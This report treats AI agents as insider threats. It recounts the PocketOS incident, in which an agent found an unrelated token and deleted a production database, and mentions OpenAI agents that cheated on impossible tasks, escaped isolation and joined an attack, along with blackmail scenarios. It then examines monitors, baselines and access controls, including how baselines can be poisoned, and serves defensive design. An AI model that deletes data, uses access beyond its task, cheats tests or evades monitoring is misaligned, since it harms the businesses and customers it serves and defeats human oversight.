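On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. Customers were using that database at the time. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He said the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't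 match.

The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realizing that it could also delete data. The agent sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the data was gone in nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who no longer had their bookings.

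Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on the main points, including that the token had more access than the work required. But Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab lists several kinds and concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to pick. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed every recent backup. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate copies for disasters and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. PocketOS got its data back, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane didn't know this when he wrote his account, about 30 hours after the deletion.

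The agent later wrote what Crane calls a confession, admitting it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence, especially when an angry owner has just asked for one. The records of its requests are better evidence, and they are consistent with the agent being mistaken about what the volume contained while it pursued its assigned task. Even so, the agent looked for another credential when the first didn't work, and that kind of search makes small gaps in a sandbox dangerous.

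Written instructions didn't stop the agent from deleting a storage volume. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't strictly cover it, but a sensible employee would have seen that it applied even more to a database. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the token system and the software that handles deletions.

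Railway has since made that kind of change. Its website already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and Railway now applies the same delay to the older route that the agent used, which had carried out deletions immediately. The delay works regardless of why an agent wants to delete something, and it gives a person two days to notice. Monitoring alone would not have helped here, because nobody can respond to an alert in nine seconds.

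### What would have stopped each incident

The table includes Anthropic's tests along with the three main incidents. Its judgments have the benefit of hindsight.

| Incident | Kind | What isolation would have stopped | What monitoring or review would have caught | What neither would have prevented | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unintended goal | The message board and the route out, if agents had not shared a package service | The early signs, which it did catch. Staff let the run continue. | The wish to pass an impossible task by cheating | Hugging Face |
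| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Mistake | All three intrusions, if the test environments had been offline | The intrusions while they were happening | The false belief that the targets were simulated | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Meta, March 2026 | Mistake | The unapproved post, and the exposure if the change had needed a second approval | The wrong answer, if someone had checked it before anyone used it | A person's willingness to trust the advice | Unclear |
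| PocketOS, April 2026 | Mistake | The deletion, with a narrower token or a delay | The request, but only if a person had to approve it first | The wrong guess about what the volume held | PocketOS, within ten minutes |

Isolation does well in this table partly because the missing barrier is easy to name once everyone knows the route the agent took. It may be less effective in practice. OpenAI's staff found the route, blocked it and restarted the tests, but the agents still got out. At PocketOS, by contrast, a narrower token would very likely have been enough, because the agent used the first credential that worked. The same barrier is more effective against one agent that makes a mistake than against hundreds that share ways around it.

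Monitoring failed at OpenAI because staff misjudged alerts that came in time, and at PocketOS because no alert could have come in time. A company can address the first problem with a rule that pauses the agent unless someone can explain the alert, and the second by delaying actions it can't reverse.

No outsider hijacked an agent in any of these four cases, so the table doesn't show how well either approach works against an attacker who adapts to it.

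### Few cases and missing denominators

Four incidents are too few to show which kind of failure is most common, and they aren't a random sample. PocketOS's case became public because its founder wrote about it, Meta's because a reporter saw internal documents, and OpenAI's after the victim had gone to the police. As with the human cases, most of what isolation blocked is missing from the public record, and so are many failures. ITPro cites a survey by the vendor SailPoint in which 39 percent of respondents reported that agents had accessed systems without authorization.

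Companies almost never publish the number of agents that behaved properly. Anthropic's review is an exception. Tarre reports that it covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and that the three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The proportion looks far higher in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR counted roughly 1,200 on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, at most 6 percent used the board and at most 3.5 percent joined the attack.

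The share of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack is at most about 820 times Anthropic's rate, but neither figure applies to an agent that processes invoices, because both come from tests of hacking ability. Most of Anthropic's runs may have offered no real opportunity, while OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, a great deal of time and other agents' discoveries to build on. For coding agents like the one at PocketOS, the useful comparison would be the number that had access to a powerful token and left the database alone, but nobody has published that number.

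Most findings about the causes also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Railway both sell products that they describe as remedies, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he posted his account. METR examined the agents' behavior independently, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Aircraft accident investigators are independent in this way, and they can also compare the number of crashes with the number of flights. For agents, the closest equivalent to a flight count so far is Anthropic's count of reviewed runs, and other companies could produce one from logs they already keep.

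## Can behavioral baselines detect a misbehaving agent?

The logs that would supply a count of well-behaved agents can also provide a baseline of normal behavior for spotting abnormal activity. This method appeals to people who would govern agents as insiders because nobody has to list the forbidden actions in advance. It might catch an invoice agent that extends a supplier's payment terms to shorten the overdue list, even though company policy doesn't forbid this. Its record with people is less encouraging, since software exposed only 6 percent of the financial frauds whose discovery Cummings and colleagues could trace, though their files leave out attempts that software blocked.

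### Building a baseline for the invoice agent

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team built baselines for PRODIGAL, an insider-detection system funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. They began by choosing features, which are numbers that a program can compute from the logs. PRODIGAL had more than 100 features for each employee and day, such as the number of attachments sent and the share of file activity involving removable drives. For the invoice agent, it makes sense to compute features for each run, meaning the processing of one invoice.

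A raw count means little without a comparison. PRODIGAL compared each employee's day with their other days, with everyone else's activity that day, and with their work group. Comparing a day with the employee's own history reveals whether it was unusual for them, and including everyone else's activity cancels out company-wide changes, such as a month-end rush. In this trial, ranking each day against the employee's own history worked best. The invoice agent has no colleagues, but the company can compare a run with earlier runs for the same supplier and use runs for similar suppliers as a peer group.

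The table shows how one run might compare with the past, using invented figures.

| Feature | Typical run | This run | Past runs at least as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool requests | 9 | 11 | 20% |
| Supplier records read | 1 | 6 | 0.5% |
| Bank details edited | No | Yes | 1% |
| Payment compared with the supplier's average | 1.0 times | 2.5 times | 4% |

The simplest score is the product of the last column, 0.20 × 0.005 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0000004. A lower score means a more unusual run. Multiplying treats the features as unrelated, so it exaggerates how unusual a run is if the agent usually reads several records whenever it edits bank details. One of PRODIGAL's best detectors handled this by creating fake days, drawing each feature separately at random from the real data to break the links between features. It then trained a classifier to tell the real days from the fakes. If the classifier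 labeled a new day as fake, that day probably had an unusual combination of values, even if each value was ordinary.

Finally, the company sets an alert threshold. It could score the last 10,000 runs, which cover 50 working days of invoices, and set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of those runs fell below. About two of each day's 200 invoices would then trigger an alert even if nothing was wrong.

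### Rare harm and false alarms

Whether those alerts are worth reading depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful runs are. Suppose a larger company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, and one of those runs is harmful. Its detector catches 95 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

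*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

| | 1 harmful run in 10,000 | 400 harmful runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 0.95 | 380 |
| False alerts a day | 100 | 96 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 80% |

The same detector is nearly useless in one column and very good in the other. When one run in 10,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent for half the alerts to be real.

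In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that when attacks on a computer network are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. His example was a small office whose computers recorded 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would produce one false alert for every two true ones. If it wrongly flagged one event in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alerts would be real. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag the rest, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his office.

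He also thought staff would stop trusting a detector well before that point. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people running power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

A baseline can be worth using even when few of its alerts are real. If one of the invoice agent's runs in 10,000 is harmful, the company gets about 100 false alerts for each harmful run. At ten minutes each, investigating them takes about 17 hours over 50 working days, which is worthwhile for a 95 percent chance of stopping a €40,000 loss. Keeping people attentive through 100 false alerts in a row is harder, since OpenAI's responders did not stop a run even after an accurate alert. To help with this, the company could plant one altered invoice a day, so that about a third of the alerts contained something to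 find.

### When misbehavior becomes normal

The column with 400 harmful runs looks much better, and its harmful-run rate of 4 percent is close to the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. But the calculation assumes that the detector still catches 95 percent of harmful runs when they are that common, which is probably not true of a detector whose baseline is learned from the agent's own recent work.

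Suppose the company flags the most unusual 1 percent of runs, which is 100 a day. If 400 of a day's runs are harmful, the detector can catch at most a quarter of them, even if every run it flags is harmful. It will probably catch far fewer, because 400 runs that all lengthen a supplier's payment terms resemble one another and so look statistically ordinary, while a harmless oddity, such as an invoice in Icelandic, resembles no other run. A baseline is therefore best at finding rare harm, but when harm is rare, false alarms far outnumber true ones.

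Axelsson warned that an attacker might deliberately teach a detector to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. For example, a criminal could have several small suppliers request genuine changes of bank details each week until such requests no longer lower a run's score, and then send a false one.

The company can avoid part of the problem by building the baseline from runs that somebody has checked and then freezing it. Misbehavior will then stand out however common it later becomes. But a frozen baseline goes out of date, and each update requires people to check a new set of runs.

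### The PRODIGAL trial

PRODIGAL's trial is unusually informative because it used real records. An unnamed company supplied the logs of about 5,500 employees, each of whom generated about 1,000 recorded actions a day. A separate team led by CERT added invented misconduct, modeled on real cases, to some employees' records. The additions affected about 0.08 percent of user-days (one employee's activity on one day). Senator and colleagues learned which records had been altered only after producing their results.

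In September 2012, the planted misconduct covered 98 user-days. In the main scenario, three employees conspired to steal the company's intellectual property and start a competitor. One general detector had an AUC of 0.970, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen planted day above a randomly chosen ordinary day 97 percent of the time. But only three of the 98 planted days were among the 500 it ranked most suspicious, and 72 were in the top 5,000.

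A different detector had an AUC of only 0.806 but placed 43 of the 98 in its top 500. The researchers designed it before they knew which scenario the CERT team would use, and they built it to find a ringleader who recruits others to steal. It ignored days that didn't fit this pattern, which lowered its AUC but improved the top of its list. An office that can investigate 500 cases a month would do far better with this detector. Vendors of monitoring software often quote AUC or accuracy, but buyers should ask how many harmful cases appear among the alerts their staff have time to read.

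Senator and colleagues also found that people could not have picked the useful features by eye. When they removed the 29 features that varied least, the general detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. The planted thefts showed up mainly in combinations of features that looked unimportant on their own.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, extended the trial to 16 months, with 54 planted cases of 28 kinds. The best detector changed unpredictably from month to month, so they combined about 40 detectors into one ranking, with an average AUC of 0.85. At that AUC, in a month with about 150,000 user-days, roughly 22,500 ordinary user-days would on average rank above a planted one.

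Some individual results were good enough to be useful, despite the average. In October 2012, the best detector ranked a planted day 17th in one conspiracy and 13th in another, so an investigator who started at the top would have had a lead within 17 cases. One lead may be enough, because people can follow it to the other conspirators. But the researchers identified the best detector only afterwards. They also couldn't measure the false-alarm rate, because they didn't know whether all the real employees were innocent.

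### Invented employees and invented logs

Few companies will share their employees' records, so most researchers use the synthetic data that CERT and ExactData made for the same DARPA program. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the simulation, which produced 500 days of logs for a large organization. Each simulated employee had friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction. In one scenario, an employee whose colleagues have lost their jobs becomes unhappy, starts arriving at irregular times and uploads documents to an outside site.

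Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they had no comparable real data and chose most of the settings by judgment. Their simulated data can confirm that a detector finds employees who use removable drives unusually often, but it can't show whether such employees are more likely to be thieves. If the simulation makes unhappy employees less punctual before they steal, a detector that looks for poor punctuality will do well even if real thieves don't behave this way. The simulated logs were also much tidier than the real logs the program later used.

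*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the realism of the logs matters. The researchers had language models play the staff of three imaginary 20-person organizations, including some malicious employees, and recorded a month of activity. Five security experts rated the realism of these logs at 4.20 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.78 for CERT's. Four published detectors had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96 on the CERT data, but between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real.

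Detectors did worse when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. After training on CERT's data, three of the four labeled every record in the new dataset as an attack. A company that buys a detector tuned on another organization's records should expect to retrain it and measure its false alarms again on the company's own records.

### Anomaly detection on agent logs

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. The closest match to the invoice agent is a simulated procurement agent in *TraceAegis* (2025), by Liu, Ruan and colleagues. The TraceAegis system needs only the record of tool requests and replies, which the company's broker already has. From normal runs, it learns which tools follow which others. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each sequence is appropriate, such as which kinds of purchase should go through a particular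 approval route. TraceAegis flags a new run if its steps come in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but the conditions don't fit.

The researchers made 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the procurement agent. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught 93 percent of the abnormal runs, while the same model without the learned profile caught only 49 percent. The published scores imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 6 percent of normal runs and the model alone about 2 percent. At 6 percent, the invoice agent's company would get 12 false alerts a day, and a company with 10,000 daily runs would get 600.

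TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences in a security exercise at a technology company. In one attack, a payload hidden in a public code repository made an agent write its report before it finished checking the code. The payload also replaced an ordinary link with a script that would open an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both changes. This is good evidence that a baseline can reveal some hijacked agents, but a detection rate doesn't show how many ordinary runs would also set off an alert.

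The fraudulent invoice sent from a real supplier's e-mail account would be harder to catch, because the agent takes the same steps as when a supplier really has changed banks. TraceAegis also never drops a relation between tools after learning it as normal, so if the training set includes harmful runs, later good runs won't correct the profile.

*LumiMAS* (2025), which monitors groups of agents working together, had an even less realistic mix of cases. Only 100 of the 800 logs in one of its test sets were normal. A detector that flagged none of those 100 could still raise false alarms on about 3 percent of normal runs overall. The larger company would need a rate below 0.01 percent, and showing that takes about 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

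### How agents differ from employees

Baselines are less suitable for agents than for employees, partly because an agent's work can vary more. Employees keep roughly the same job from week to week, but a general-purpose agent may repair software in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon. If its normal work includes almost anything, very little will look abnormal. The invoice agent is much easier to monitor because its runs resemble one another, which is also why the company can write good rules for it.

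Switching an agent to a new model can abruptly change its normal behavior. When Yu and colleagues gave three models the same prompts to play office workers, the agents running on DeepSeek often kept revising documents late into the evening, sometimes until midnight, while those running on OpenAI's and Google's models didn't. A baseline of working hours built from the OpenAI or Google agents would have flagged the DeepSeek agents' ordinary work, and one built from the DeepSeek agents would have missed a late-night intrusion.

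Peer groups also become less informative. A dishonest accountant stands out partly because the other accountants are honest. If a company runs 50 copies of one model and a planted instruction works on all of them, every copy's behavior changes on the same day. PRODIGAL's designers canceled out company-wide changes by comparing activity with everybody else's that day, but this would cancel out the attack too. The company should keep comparing agents with their own earlier work and investigate if all of them suddenly change.

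Speed also matters more with agents. PRODIGAL needed about 20 days to load and process a month of records, and a version for security staff ran once a week. That is tolerable for a theft that unfolds over a month but far too slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. But the invoice agent's drafts wait for a manager until the end of the day, which leaves time to score them all and hold the suspicious ones.

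Other differences between agents and human insiders favor the company, including the agent's more complete logs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and caution that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence. For example, a complete log shows which e-mail an account number came from, but not whether the supplier sent that e-mail.

An investigator can also replay an agent's work. DoVer, a method described by Wang and colleagues, changes the message or plan suspected of causing a failure and runs the rest of the task again to see whether the outcome changes. Another method restores the exact state just before the suspected step, so that nothing earlier differs. Automatic replays could leave people far fewer false alerts to review. Suppose a replay test keeps 95 percent of true alerts and dismisses 95 percent of false ones. The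 company with one harmful run in 10,000 would be left with about five false alerts a day instead of 100, and about 15 percent of its remaining alerts would be real. This assumes the replay test doesn't tend to fail on the same runs as the baseline.

The largest advantage of monitoring an agent rather than an employee is that the company can generate examples of normal behavior on demand. Before switching to a new model, it can run the agent on 10,000 old invoices whose correct handling it already knows, build a new baseline from some of the good runs and measure the false-alarm rate on the others. An employer can't ask a new accountant to process the last 50 days of invoices 20 times. Testing on old invoices solves much of the problem with model updates and some of the problem with contaminated baselines, as long as the old invoices resemble the new ones.

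### Comparing actions with the task

A company can also check whether an action serves the task it gave the agent, however common the action is. Ordinary code can do this, for example by checking that a payment matches an order, or a second model can review the proposed action against the task. Wang and colleagues describe AudAgent, a system that translates a written privacy policy into formal rules and checks an agent's data handling against them.

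The two methods fail in different places.

| | Action fits the task | Action doesn't fit the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | First invoice from a new foreign supplier: the baseline gives a false alert. | Reading the payroll to settle an invoice: both methods should flag it. |
| **Common** | Routine payment: neither method flags it. | Changing payment terms to shorten the overdue list: only the task check flags it once the habit is established. |

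The bottom-right case matters most for an agent pursuing an unintended goal, because the agent may repeat whatever works. A task check doesn't become more tolerant when behavior is repeated. It also works on an agent's first run, before any history exists, and a model update doesn't affect it if the reviewer is ordinary code.

Its weakness is that it depends on a clearly stated task. "Process this invoice under these rules" gives a reviewer specific rules to check against, but "keep our customers happy" would justify almost any refund. If the reviewer is a model, planted text in an invoice might also mislead it. A false bank account in an otherwise genuine invoice still fits the task. A baseline might flag that run because the supplier has never changed banks before, but a rule requiring a phone call for every such change already covers it. Once people know which feature matters, a rule is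 usually better than a statistical score, so the baseline is mainly useful for finding problems nobody has thought of.

### A trial that would settle the question

DARPA's program is a good model for testing whether baselines add anything for agents. A company with 10,000 agent runs a day could let an independent team plant 100 harmful runs among a million ordinary ones over 100 days. The planted runs should include mistakes, prompt injection and the pursuit of unintended goals, and the broker should discard any resulting payments. With 100 planted runs, a measured detection rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

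A baseline and a task check should each score every run without access to the other's results. For a fair comparison, both should have the same alert limit, perhaps 20 a day, and get credit only for harm that staff could stop before it became permanent. The company should change the agent's model halfway through the test. In a separate copy of the records, the planting team should increase one kind of misbehavior from 0.01 percent of runs to 4 percent, to see whether the baseline stops flagging it. Auditors would also need to check a random sample of unflagged runs against outside evidence, such as suppliers' statements, because those runs may contain real harm that nobody planted.

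The baseline's value depends on how many harmful runs it catches that the task check misses. If it catches 20 such runs out of the 100, the company should use both methods. If it catches only one or two, the money would be better spent on clearer task descriptions and better task checks, and the logs would still be available for investigations.

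## Do access reviews, deterrence and dismissal work on agents?

Baselines and task checks cover what an agent does with its access. In an access review, a company checks whether the agent should still have that access, as auditors already require for employees. Insider-threat programs also use measures that work because a person has something to lose, such as a job or a good name.

### How an access review works

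Suppose the company reviews the access rights of its accounts-payable staff every quarter. Its identity system, the software that records who may use what, lists each person's rights, such as Ana Silva's right to draft payments. It sends each entry to the person responsible, usually the employee's manager but sometimes the administrator of the accounting system. That reviewer confirms or revokes the right. The system removes the revoked rights and records every decision for the auditors.

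Companies need these reviews mainly because employees accumulate rights. Silva might start in purchasing, where she creates orders, then move to the warehouse, where she confirms deliveries, and then to accounts payable. Each new manager requests the rights she needs, but nobody has much reason to ask for her old ones to be removed. After two moves, she can order goods, confirm that they arrived and draft the payment, although nobody decided that one employee should be able to do all three. Martin and Mercer note that security specialists call this privilege creep, and say developers should design AI systems to minimize it. An agent can accumulate rights without changing jobs if its team adds a permission whenever a task fails for lack of one.

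### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

*Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) describes a real quarterly review in which 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 access rights held by 10,891 employees. They kept 93.9 percent of the rights, revoked 1.2 percent and left the rest undecided.

Most of those rights were probably legitimate, so the low revocation rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. But *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten specialists, when interviewed, estimated on average that 22.8 percent of rights in mid-sized and large organizations are excessive. If that was true of Groll's company, its reviewers removed about one excessive right in 18. The estimate is only a judgment, and two of the paper's four authors work for a company that sells review software. But even if just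 5 percent were excessive, the reviewers missed three-quarters of them.

Groll and his co-authors also built software that looks for approvals other reviewers would probably not have given. It flagged 33 approvals in one large application, and people who knew the company confirmed that 30 were mistakes. In one case, a system administrator had approved four rights for two employees who had left in the previous month. Their manager knew they had left and had marked their other rights for removal.

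Reviewers have little incentive to be strict. Revoking a right that somebody needs brings a complaint the same day, while keeping an unnecessary one usually has no visible effect. One of the specialists told Baumer and colleagues about a company that made reviewers write a note for each right, until one reviewer typed question marks in every box.

Reviewers can do better when they know what each job requires. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 participants, mostly students, a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked them to review 160 access rights, half of them excessive. They removed about three-quarters of the excessive ones. When the software preselected "reject" for every right, participants removed more rights overall, but their decisions were no more accurate.

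### Why a quarterly review misses agents

Suppose the company starts a new copy of the invoice agent for each invoice, and each copy runs for three minutes. At 200 invoices a day, about 13,000 copies start and finish between quarterly reviews. A list of the copies running at the time of the review would show one or two. If all the copies share a permanent account, the account will be on the list, but its manager still can't tell which rights each invoice required.

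The identity system also needs someone to send the list to. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) that only 15 percent of surveyed organizations had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. In the same survey, 53 percent had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Some agents would not be on the list. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) of 418 IT and security professionals, 82 percent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

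Other agents are hidden from reviewers because they use a person's identity. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a third survey by the association, with 228 respondents. Some agents worked under a human user's identity at 31 percent of organizations, and some used a shared account at 43 percent. If the invoice agent uses Silva's login, her manager reviews whether Silva needs her access rights. She does, so the agent keeps them too, whether or not it needs them. Giving the agent its own identity would at least put it on a separate line in the review.

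Security vendors commissioned all three surveys, and two of the vendors helped write the questions, so the answers about what organizations do are more useful than those about what respondents believe. For example, 74 percent of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but nobody checked their agents' permissions. A more useful finding is that a third of the respondents didn't know how often their organization replaced its agents' credentials.

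### Permissions that expire with the task

A company can avoid much of this problem by granting rights for one task at a time. For the invoice agent, this could work as follows:

1. An invoice arrives, and the broker finds the matching order and delivery record.
2. The broker issues a permission to draft one payment to the supplier on that order, up to the unpaid value of the delivered goods. The permission lasts ten minutes.
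3. The agent drafts the payment, and the broker cancels the permission.
4. If the agent doesn't finish in time, the permission expires, and another attempt requires a new one.

Here, an access right expires unless software reissues it, instead of lasting until a person removes it in a quarterly review. This change turns a personnel practice into a software control.

For a busy agent, a permission's narrow scope matters more than its short lifetime. Processing 200 invoices at three minutes each takes ten hours, so an agent that handles them one at a time will have permission to draft some payment for most of the day. But each permission covers a single order, and a hijacked agent can't use it to pay anyone else.

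People still have to review the broker's rule for issuing permissions, but that is one rule instead of 13,000 sets of rights. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, similarly argues that access reviews add less value when a company has automated granting and removing access. The company can also test whether the agent needs a particular right by removing it from a copy of the agent and rerunning last quarter's invoices. If none fail, the right is probably unnecessary, although this test would miss a right needed only at year-end.

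Expiring permissions don't prevent misuse during the ten minutes, and a permission that renews automatically is permanent in practice. The broker must also be able to determine what access a task needs. It can do this for an invoice from the order and delivery record, but a coding agent may discover halfway through a repair that it needs another server. Many companies then have a person approve each request, which leads to much the same problem as the quarterly review.

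### How often people approve agents' requests

Gautam warns about users who say yes without reading, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 testers to use the agent for coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.

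The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because roughly five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. That gap is very large, although Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with the check, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code.

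Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got better results from 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of the overreaching ones. They saw far fewer requests than a programmer does, and all were in plain language, but the two experiments differ too much to show which of these differences helped.

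Yan also had some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. These rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the company should choose "never" for anything it already knows the invoice agent shouldn't do.

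Many people stop answering the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Prompts can also be uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

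Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, and that users be able to reject an entire approach as well as a single action. The second recommendation matters when an agent responds to a refusal by trying another way to reach the same goal. If a manager refuses to let the invoice agent extend one supplier's payment terms, it might next ask to change the invoice date, so the manager needs a way to rule out all edits meant to shorten the overdue list.

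People may also pay more attention when asked to approve larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Users may have rejected some plans because of their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that people were reading the plans.

### Measures that depend on a stake in the outcome

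Access reviews limit what an employee can do. Other personnel measures give the employee a reason not to do harm, and it is harder to give an agent such a reason.

| Measure | Does it have any hold on an agent? | What could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Little. A threat in the instructions may work only as another instruction. | Deterring people who might tamper with the agent |
| Loyalty | Uncertain. Prompts and training can change conduct. | Training, and tests of how the agent behaves |
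| Help for a troubled employee | Not in the usual sense, but working conditions affect conduct. | Achievable tasks, and a way to hand back the others |
| Dismissal | It ends the agent's access but may not influence it beforehand. | Revoking credentials, retraining the model or withdrawing the version |
| Prosecution | None. | Liability for the deployer, and prosecution of people who misuse the agent |

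Deterrence requires someone who expects to be caught and cares about the consequences. The copy of the agent that handles today's invoice will have finished long before anyone finds an error. A developer can penalize bad behavior in training, but that changes the model rather than giving it a reason to hold back. Threats in an agent's instructions might still have some effect. The instructions that reduced cheating in Kouremetis's tests included a threat, but they also listed the forbidden behaviors, and the list alone may explain the reduction. Threatening to replace an agent could even backfire, since Anthropic's blackmail scenario began with an agent facing replacement.

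Gardner and colleagues report that insider misbehavior is less common where employees feel supported by their organization. Martin and Mercer suggest that telling some models in a prompt that they are happy, loyal employees might make them more trustworthy. They give no evidence that this works, but a company could easily test it by running its forged invoices with and without the prompt. The agent also has to be loyal to the right party. A more loyal agent might have been more willing to help the founder in Lynch and colleagues' scenario hide his payment from investors.

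The CERT guide also advises employers to deal with workplace problems early and to organize work so that it causes less stress and fewer mistakes. This advice carries over fairly well to agents. In the OpenAI incident, nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any model. The company can reduce similar pressure by letting the invoice agent hand back an invoice it can't match, without counting this as a failure. It can check whether this reduces false matches without deciding whether an agent can feel stress.

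### Withdrawing a model version

A company can dismiss an agent by ending its access, but many companies are poorly prepared for this. In Baron's survey, only 29 percent of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. In the Cloud Security Alliance's larger survey, only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents. The Alliance calls the permissions that retired agents leave behind "retirement debt". These permissions are similar to the accounts left open in the sabotage cases.

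If a company dismisses one dishonest accountant and its other 49 are honest, the problem is solved. But if it finds a fault in one of 50 agents running the same model with the same instructions, stopping that agent leaves the same fault in the other 49. To remove a fault in the model, the company has to withdraw that version from all 50. This is more thorough than dismissing an employee, but it also stops all the agents' work, so the company needs a tested replacement or enough staff to take over.

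The same fact makes faults easier to find. If each of the 50 agents handles 200 invoices a day, a fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 will appear about once a day across the company, but only about once every 50 working days in any single agent. The company should group incidents by model version and instructions, because keeping a separate file on each agent, like an employee's personnel file, would hide the pattern.

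Before withdrawing a version, the company should check that the model is at fault. If the wrong payments resulted from the instruction to keep overdue invoices low, a new model with the same instruction may make them too. Retraining, usually by the developer, is another option. Anthropic's early attempts to train away blackmail improved results on similar tests without making the model behave well more generally, so a retrained model needs new tests. Other companies will keep using a faulty version until they hear about the problem or the developer withdraws it everywhere.

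### Who answers for the harm

When the invoice agent sends €40,000 to a criminal, the supplier still wants to be paid, so the company bears the loss first. It may then try to recover some of the money from the bank or the model's developer, depending on the law and its contracts.

Companies have not settled who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. When Baron asked, 28 percent of respondents named security or IT teams, 25 percent named development or engineering, and 18 percent named business or product owners. Six percent named the user who started the agent, and 15 percent were unsure.

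Some critics think that calling agents employees or insiders makes this worse, because it gives the company someone else to blame. The comparison is already common. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes among its texts Anthropic's description of a misaligned model as acting like "a previously-trusted coworker or employee" who turns against the company's objectives. Baron's figures show that companies disagree about responsibility, but not that such language is the cause. Researchers could test whether it is by describing the same incident to two groups of managers, calling the agent a "digital employee" for one group and "payment software" for the other, and asking who should be held responsible.

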